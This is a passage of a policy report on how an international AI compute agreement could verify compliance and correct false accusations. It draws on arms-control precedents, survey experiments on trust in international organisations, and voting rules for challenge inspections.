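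Özkaraca and Pratt also mention a real case that may have involved a false finding. After Bolivia's presidential election in 2019, observers from the Organization of American States (OAS) alleged serious irregularities in the vote count. Later analyses questioned the reliability of these claims, but the allegations had already helped the opposition force President Evo Morales from office. It is unclear how the dispute affected trust in the OAS. Finding out would require surveying the same governments or citizens before and after the criticism appeared.

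Bush and Prather have since extended their work on observers to elections in the United States and Georgia, according to RJISSF, an online forum for security scholars that held a roundtable on their book *Monitors and Meddlers*. The research now depends less on one Tunisian election, but elections still differ from arms control, because hardly anyone has the first-hand experience of data centres that citizens have of voting.

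### Criticism of international organisations

A monitoring body also has to worry about what governments say about it. *Legitimacy Politics* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) reports an experiment, first published in 2021, with nearly 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their confidence in organisations such as the United Nations (UN) and the International Monetary Fund from 0 to 10. Some first read one sentence of praise or criticism of the organisation, attributed to governments, civil society groups or the organisation itself.

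Criticism lowered confidence in an organisation by 0.28 points on average, and praise raised it by 0.24. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that confidence is easier to lower than to raise, but a gap of 0.04 points is weak support for that. Their evidence that the speaker matters is stronger. Praise from governments and civil society groups raised confidence, but organisations' praise of themselves had no significant effect. Comments about an organisation's procedures mattered about as much as those about its results, which suggests that a monitoring body cannot rely on accuracy alone to maintain trust.

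A much larger experiment, Ghassim's (2024) *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, measured the views of more than 32,000 people in ten countries on the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Criticism by governments and protests by citizens did limited damage, which varied by organisation. An organisation's own public statements and reforms did not raise support when nobody had attacked the organisation, but they generally cancelled out the effect of an attack.

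The accused state's response also affects support for punishing it. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) presented the American public and a global sample of diplomatic elites with allegations of military aggression and human rights abuses. Support for punishment fell when the accused government denied the facts or claimed special circumstances. Attacks on the law or the institutions behind it had no significant effect. A rebuttal from an international organisation fully offset the denials among the public, but only partly offset the claims of special circumstances.

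For an AI agreement, this suggests that a monitoring body could more easily rebut an accused state's claim that it never ran a job than its claim that the job was safety research, which the treaty exempts. But if the body's finding is false, its rebuttal will be wrong too. In such an experiment, the organisation's word can restore support for punishing an innocent state just as effectively as for punishing a guilty one.

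All these effects are averages, measured after people read a sentence or a short text once. In practice, a false finding could stay in the news for months, and governments would study it more closely than survey respondents do, so the effects could be larger. They could also be smaller, because people outside a survey hear several conflicting accounts and may pay little attention to any of them.

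### Whether admitting a mistake restores trust

In the example of the observer who starts out 80% confident in the body, a retraction would help if careful bodies were more likely than biased ones to make one. Suppose a careful body promptly retracts a false finding 80% of the time and a biased body does so 20% of the time. A prompt retraction then raises the observer's confidence from 29% to 62%, and five clean reviews are enough to bring it back to 80%. If the body refuses to retract, confidence falls to 9%, and returning to 80% takes 19 clean reviews.

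A retraction changes confidence in a monitoring body only if the body had a choice. If a leaked document or a court forces every body to retract, whether careful or biased, observers can't tell from the retraction which kind it is, and confidence stays at 29%.

The same figures show why a body might hide its mistakes. Suppose it discovers a false finding that nobody outside has noticed. If it confesses, confidence falls from 80% to 62%. If it says nothing, confidence stays at 80% unless somebody finds out, and then falls to 9%. A body that cared only about its average reputation would confess only if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 26%. As long as it said nothing, the wrongly accused state would remain condemned.

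Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment gives some support to the fear that an organisation loses trust by admitting its errors. When respondents read that an organisation had spoken negatively about itself, their confidence in it fell. But these were general statements about poor performance or undemocratic procedures. The experiment did not test statements that an organisation had found and corrected a particular error, which people might judge more kindly.

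Psychologists have tested apologies more directly, though with individuals. In 2004, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. When the accusation was of incompetence, viewers trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial. When it was of dishonesty, the denial worked better, perhaps because people think honest people can make mistakes but only dishonest people cheat. A monitoring body that admits a sensor was broken might therefore regain trust fairly well, while one that admits it favoured an ally might confirm people's suspicions about it.

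The closest evidence on international organisations comes from Ghassim, who found that statements and reforms neutralised criticism. But those results concern criticism in general, and respondents did not learn that the organisation had wrongly condemned anyone. Trust may also recover more slowly than Bayes' rule predicts. In experiments with weather forecasts, users continued to distrust a source after its accuracy had improved.

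Governments that made false accusations, such as those about the Kara Sea earthquake and the *Yinhe*, have seldom admitted the error clearly, so there is little historical evidence on how an admission affects trust. A prompt apology might have shortened either dispute, but no comparable case included an apology.

On this evidence, a prompt and voluntary correction probably repairs some trust in a monitoring body's competence, but there is much less reason to expect it to repair trust in the body's impartiality. Trust in its discretion is the hardest to restore, because the body can withdraw a false finding but can't undo a leaked inspection report that has taught a rival a company's training methods.

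## Procedures for testing, rejecting and correcting accusations

A monitoring body that wrongly condemns a state may need years to regain trust, so it is better to catch mistakes before that point, while the evidence is still ambiguous. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly harsh responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a precautionary pause and a partial penalty. They say little about what the accused state may see or contest at each step, although an innocent state's chance of clearing itself depends on this.

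### From clarification to penalty

A site with 20,000 chips and 75 million unexplained chip-hours could have hidden a run of 10^26 operations, which takes about 69 million chip-hours. The easiest response is to ask the operator for an explanation. If the operator finds the log of a customer's job that used 10 million chip-hours, the unexplained total falls to 65 million, which is too few for such a run, and the inspectors can close the case.

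To answer an accusation, the operator has to see the inspectors' calculation, including which jobs they could not confirm and what utilisation they assumed. The inspectors give away little by sharing it, since most of the data came from the operator. Sharing is harder if the case began with a tip, because the details could expose the informant.

A guilty operator could use the delay to continue a forbidden run, but 20,000 chips supply only 480,000 chip-hours a day. The whole run would take them about 145 days, so they would complete 7% of it in ten days. The greater danger is that the operator deletes its logs, which takes minutes. The inspectors should therefore already hold copies, or at least lock the records before asking for them.

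If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the inspectors can investigate the site more closely than they could investigate every site. They might re-run more of its jobs, interview more of its staff and assign more analysts. Baker and colleagues compare this to the IAEA's practice of having a nuclear plant retake its inventory, which is slow and expensive. They consider the expense partly a benefit because it gives operators a reason to keep good records. However, the expense also gives rivals a reason to raise doubts about a competitor's largest data centre.

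Inspectors who check more records also find more innocent errors. If one log in 200 is faulty, inspectors will usually find one faulty log or none in 100 logs, but about ten in 2,000. The accused should be able to see how many records the inspectors checked and compare its error rate with the rate at sites that nobody suspects.

More intrusive verification puts the operator's secrets at risk. Inspectors might normally learn from an automated test only whether a job complied, which is a single bit of information, but a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. The inspectors could also ask for people to examine the operator's records, starting with the operator's own employees. At the extreme, the inspectors would read the code themselves.

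An innocent operator may refuse at this point. Baker and colleagues mention treating refusal either as evidence of a real violation or as a separate breach of procedure. The second is fairer, because a state that refused in order to protect military secrets would then be held responsible only for refusing. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a middle way. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means, and the inspectors' report assesses how far it cooperated.

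In extreme cases, the inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, a pause at this site would cost about $1 million a day, not counting lost customers. It would stop a run under way in the building, but would not affect one that had already finished or was taking place elsewhere. If the lost customers would go to the accuser's own companies, the accuser gains from every extra day the accusation stays unresolved. A pause should therefore expire after a fixed time unless the inspectors find something new, and the accuser could be required to switch off an equal number of chips.

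The harshest response to an ambiguous finding is to impose part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, without proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest this to stop a state from building a large violation out of many ambiguous small ones. Suppose a state loses 10 points for each ambiguous finding, and that a cheating state has six findings a year and a compliant state has two. The cheating state then loses 40 points more a year than the compliant one, but the compliant state still loses 20. If poor record-keeping gives a compliant state six findings as well, the penalty gives that state no reason to comply. Extra inspections would be a safer partial penalty than a fine or the loss of chips, because inspectors can stop them as soon as an explanation turns up.

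### The Standing Consultative Commission

Governments may answer a request for clarification more frankly in private. Baker and colleagues quote Krass, who in a 1985 study called continuing consultation in a commission of experts perhaps the most important form of cooperation between parties. The best-known example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to deal with questions about their first agreements on strategic missiles and missile defences. Their delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

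Outsiders know the early cases mainly from a summary that the US State Department gave the Senate in 1978. In 1973, the United States noticed new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile bases. The silos might have broken the freeze on missile launchers, but the Soviet delegation said they were launch control posts. After collecting more intelligence, the United States accepted this explanation and closed the matter in 1977. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the work inside from satellites. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but reduced their size by about half. It also asked why a Soviet air-defence radar had tracked missiles in flight. The tracking, which might have been a forbidden test, soon stopped.

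Privacy let the United States drop its suspicion about the silos without publicly retracting it, and let the Soviet Union stop using the radar in this way without confessing. Few people had heard the charge about the silos, so Moscow did not need anyone to clear its name.

The commission could not resolve a dispute in which one government kept lying. In 1983, the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location and direction broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government insisted it was for tracking satellites. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of the violation in 1984, but the Soviet foreign minister admitted it only in 1989. American critics of arms control also complained that the commission hid violations to protect the agreements, and its secrecy made that complaint hard to answer.

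An AI commission of this kind could handle disputes that the proposed US-China incident channel would leave out, such as those over missing chip-hours. It would work best for honest mistakes. But two governments meeting in private could agree to each drop a valid complaint without the other members of the agreement ever finding out.

### Russia's biological weapons allegations

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members have never agreed on a verification system, and the last major attempt failed in 2001, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* A state that suspects another of a violation can request consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

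In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities, and said the money was for storing dangerous germs safely and detecting outbreaks. Both sides agreed that the United States had funded the laboratories, but they disagreed about the purpose. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

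Russia then requested a formal consultative meeting, which only Cuba had done before. In 1997, Cuba had accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the members could not reach a definite conclusion. When the members met in Geneva in August and September 2022 to consider Russia's accusation, Russia presented its questions and documents, and the United States and Ukraine answered them. Many governments found the answers convincing, but Russia did not. Because the meeting made decisions by consensus, it ended without a verdict.

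In October, Russia made the first ever complaint under Article VI of the convention. It proposed an investigation by a commission of all 15 Security Council members. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

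The consultation let the accused governments put their answer on record, and the vote showed how little support Russia had. Neither established what the laboratories had been doing, because nobody took samples or interviewed scientists on behalf of the members. The public evidence doesn't support the accusation. But the vote rejected an investigation without clearing the accused governments, and Russia could say afterwards that they had blocked the inquiry.

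Russia's proposed commission would have been a poor remedy, since the accuser and the accused would both have sat on it. A team of independent scientists with access to the laboratories might have persuaded some governments that abstained. An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would have the same weakness, because the United States and China could each veto an investigation of themselves.

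### Votes to stop or approve an inspection

A treaty with inspectors needs a rule for when a suspicion justifies an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approve it within 96 hours.

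| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes required | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the accuser | Helps the accused |
| May the accuser and the accused vote? | No | No |
| Time to answer another state's request for clarification | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Possible penalties for an abusive request | Paying for the inspection | Paying for preparations, losing the right to request inspections or sit on the council for a time |

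Suppose a third of each council always sides with the accuser, a third with the accused, and the rest judge each request on its merits. Under the chemical rule, a baseless request goes ahead even if every impartial member votes to stop it, because its opponents have only 27 votes. Under the test-ban rule, a well-founded request needs the votes of 13 of the 17 impartial members, so it fails if five of them abstain. The chemical rule therefore protects better against inaction but worse against abuse than the test-ban rule.

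If the test-ban council split in the same proportions as the IAEA's vote on Iran in June 2025, about 28 members would vote for an inspection, which would not be enough for it to take place. Under the chemical weapons rule, the same split would produce only about four votes to stop the inspection, so it would go ahead.

The test-ban treaty also restricts the evidence for an inspection request to data from the monitoring network and technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, which excludes informants. This rule would have excluded a source like Curveball, but in an AI agreement it would also exclude testimony from an honest engineer who knew about a hidden data centre.

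Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection is easier to continue than to start. Inspectors report within 25 days and carry on unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. Drilling needs a separate majority in favour. An AI agreement could also set different voting rules for different activities. A visit to count chips might go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, while reading a company's code would need a vote in favour.

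Both treaties' penalties apply to frivolous or abusive requests. A mistaken request may be neither, so the penalties would not discourage a government that sincerely believes a weak case. This limit is sensible. If governments expected a penalty whenever inspectors found nothing, they would request inspections only when they were already almost certain of a violation and had little need for an inspection.

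### Why chemical challenge inspections have gone unused

The OPCW noted in July 2025 that no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Member states have repeatedly asked its staff to stay ready for one. States have made many accusations, however. In the convention's first five years alone, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection.

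The voting rule can't be the main reason, because requests are so hard to stop. Russia, for example, would have little chance of collecting the 31 votes needed to stop one. It has had no seat on the council since losing its seat in the 2023 election, and in November 2026 it received 46 votes for a new term while Poland and Estonia each received more than 110, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026).

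Russia's accusers have nevertheless chosen other routes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Ukraine asked the OPCW in July 2025 to investigate Russia's alleged use of banned chemicals at the front, which may need the support of most member states. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, called in November 2026 for the OPCW to identify those responsible. The accusers may have chosen these routes because much of the evidence is on Ukraine's side of the front, where Ukraine can invite inspectors without challenging anyone.

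Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame great-power patrons for the lack of requests. Under the chemical rule, these patrons could not easily block an inspection, but they could retaliate, for instance by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. This may help explain why nobody challenged Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah, the previous November and reported no banned activity.

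An accuser also risks more by requesting an inspection than by making its accusation in a speech, so a government that wants others to keep suspecting the accused is better off not requesting one. It would have to tell the OPCW what its suspicion rests on, which could expose its sources. The accused can then delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, which is long enough to clean up some sites. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused will say the result clears it, as China did after the search of the *Yinhe*.

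The disuse of challenge inspections is bad for innocent states, because nobody withdraws an accusation that hasn't been tested. Disuse also makes inspections harder to request. After almost 30 years without one, the first request would look like an extraordinary act of hostility. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, six of eight detailed proposals for AI agreements include challenge inspections, so their designers would have to find a way to make them routine.

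### Inspections without an accusation

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would do this, and nobody would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. But the proposal does not specify how to set the triggers. If a country has 400 monitored sites and each has one false alarm every ten years, inspectors will visit 40 compliant sites a year.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to automatic inspections. It scores verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, with extra weight for access and for inspections that a state cannot delay or refuse. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, came first with 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. But the score measures how intensive verification is, not how accurate it is, so an automatic trigger that mostly sent inspectors to compliant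 sites would raise a treaty's score as much as a reliable one.

A trigger can also be unfair without anyone intending it. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns of this in discussing a US proposal to use AI to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2025, 113 states submitted voluntary reports, but 74 restricted access to theirs. An AI system that learned from the public reports would scrutinise the 39 more open states most closely. Likewise, a trigger for data centres would fire more often in a country that publishes its electricity data than in one that hides it.

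The same article recommends treating AI flags as leads. The accused state would receive a notice with reasons and have time to reply in writing, and governments would consult only if questions remained. In AI monitoring, a flag would then trigger an automatic inquiry instead of an automatic inspection. The site's records could be locked at once, and inspectors would visit only if the reply was late or unconvincing. An operator could explain a faulty meter without a visit. The delay would give a dishonest operator some time, but the locked records would make it hard to destroy evidence.

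Fixed inspection quotas would be simpler. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic weapons, allowed each side to make 18 inspections a year at declared bases without alleging a violation. If the United States and China each had such a quota for data centres, either could investigate a suspicion without announcing it. The quota would reduce the need for challenge inspections but not replace them, because it would cover only declared sites and not hidden ones.

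### Parallel verification by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the running case. A technical body would collect declarations and monitoring data and pass everything on to the United States and China, which would each verify compliance separately.

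If the United States and China independently concluded that a third country had complied, that would be persuasive. But they would begin with the same declarations and data, so an error in these could mislead both. If they disagreed about each other's compliance, nobody could settle the dispute. Other countries would also have to accept that everything they told the technical body would go to both governments.

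Challenge inspections would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, and the same rule seems to apply to findings of violation. The rule protects both governments from false findings by making any finding against them nearly impossible. A country without a seat would have no such protection, and the United States and China could jointly find it in violation.

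Once the council approved an inspection, the draft's rules would be fairly balanced. The accused state would have to give access within 24 hours, and until then officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The accused and the accuser would both have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, which would limit harassment. The 40 false alarms a year in the earlier example would use up that allowance by the middle of the year.

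The lower threshold leaves much less time for clarification. The 20,000 chips in the running case would complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 35 hours. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Inspectors with permanent access to a declared site could watch the chips in the meantime, but if the suspected site is hidden, the accuser would have to wait while the run might be finishing.

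Scher and colleagues hope this timetable is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking and military strikes. But the draft does not require them to wait. A member may act on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The attacker must publish its reasons, and strikes are supposed to be a last resort, except in emergencies. An attacker that sits on the council can presumably block a ruling against itself.

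The draft also assumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. An operator that miscounted its operations and crossed the threshold by accident would therefore be presumed to be seeking superintelligence. The draft contains no right of appeal, but an appeal would do little for a state whose data centre another member had already destroyed. A rule that an independent panel must hear the accused before members act, even for only a few hours, would be more useful. It would delay the response in a real emergency, which is presumably why the draft leaves so much to individual governments.

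### The costs of further safeguards

Equipment that both sides trust would remove one reason to reject a reading. The two countries' cables served this purpose in the Joint Verification Experiment. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the devices that intercept data between chips and jointly guard the small computing clusters on which inspectors re-run jobs. These devices would take time and money to develop, and both sides would have to vet every software update. Joint approval can also hurt an innocent state if a shared device has a fault that neither side noticed, because the state can no longer challenge the reading by arguing that its rival built the device.

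Separating investigators from judges would keep the people who first suspected a state from ruling on their own suspicion. Existing bodies leave the judging to governments, which separates the roles but does not make the judgment impartial. A panel of independent experts could instead judge the facts and leave governments to choose the response. The panel would need funding and would draw on the same small pool of specialists as the inspectorate. The OPCW already has trouble funding its ordinary work. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that members had not paid about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, and that the OPCW's director-general asked all divisions to pause operations.

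Published error rates would help governments decide how far to trust a finding, but a new body could not measure them quickly. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly condemns fewer than 1% of compliant states, it would need about 300 reviews of compliant states with no false findings, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. That would take 15 years at 20 reviews a year, and the body would also have to know that those states had complied. It could measure error rates faster with staged cases, in which states volunteer sites and the inspectors do not know which ones contain a mock violation. Publishing the results for each instrument would show cheating states which one is easiest to evade, so the body might publish only the error rate of the whole process.

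The test-ban treaty already allows inspectors to attach differing observations to a report. A similar rule might have limited the damage from the leaks in the Douma case. But an inspector on loan from a friendly government could dissent in bad faith, and an honest dissenter might face pressure at home. Publishing the dissenter's calculations anonymously would let outsiders judge the argument, though colleagues could probably guess who wrote it.

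The accused also needs a chance to answer before the report goes out. Under the test-ban treaty, it gets 48 hours to comment on the draft, and its comments are attached to the report. That may be enough to correct a wrong coordinate, but it is very little time to check 75 million chip-hours of records. A longer period would do little harm at this stage if the inspectors had already secured the evidence.

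An appeal after the verdict takes longer, and someone has to decide which restrictions apply in the meantime. If a 90-day appeal suspended all of them, the 20,000 chips could complete 62% of a forbidden run before the ruling, but if it suspended none, an innocent company might go bankrupt before winning. A reasonable compromise is to keep extra monitoring in place during the appeal and suspend only irreversible penalties, such as the destruction of chips. The judges should be new to the case and able to consider new evidence, because many false findings will come from a missing record that turns up only after the verdict.

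If the appeal succeeds, the monitoring body should publish the correction as prominently as the original finding and send it to every government that received the finding. Without a deadline, this could take a long time. After the Kara Sea earthquake, the CIA took eleven weeks to correct its mistake. A compulsory correction would earn the body less trust than a voluntary one, but the wrongly accused state benefits either way and should not have to depend on the body's willingness to admit a mistake. The correction could also explain the error, unless this would expose a source, so that other states condemned on the same kind of evidence can ask for a review.
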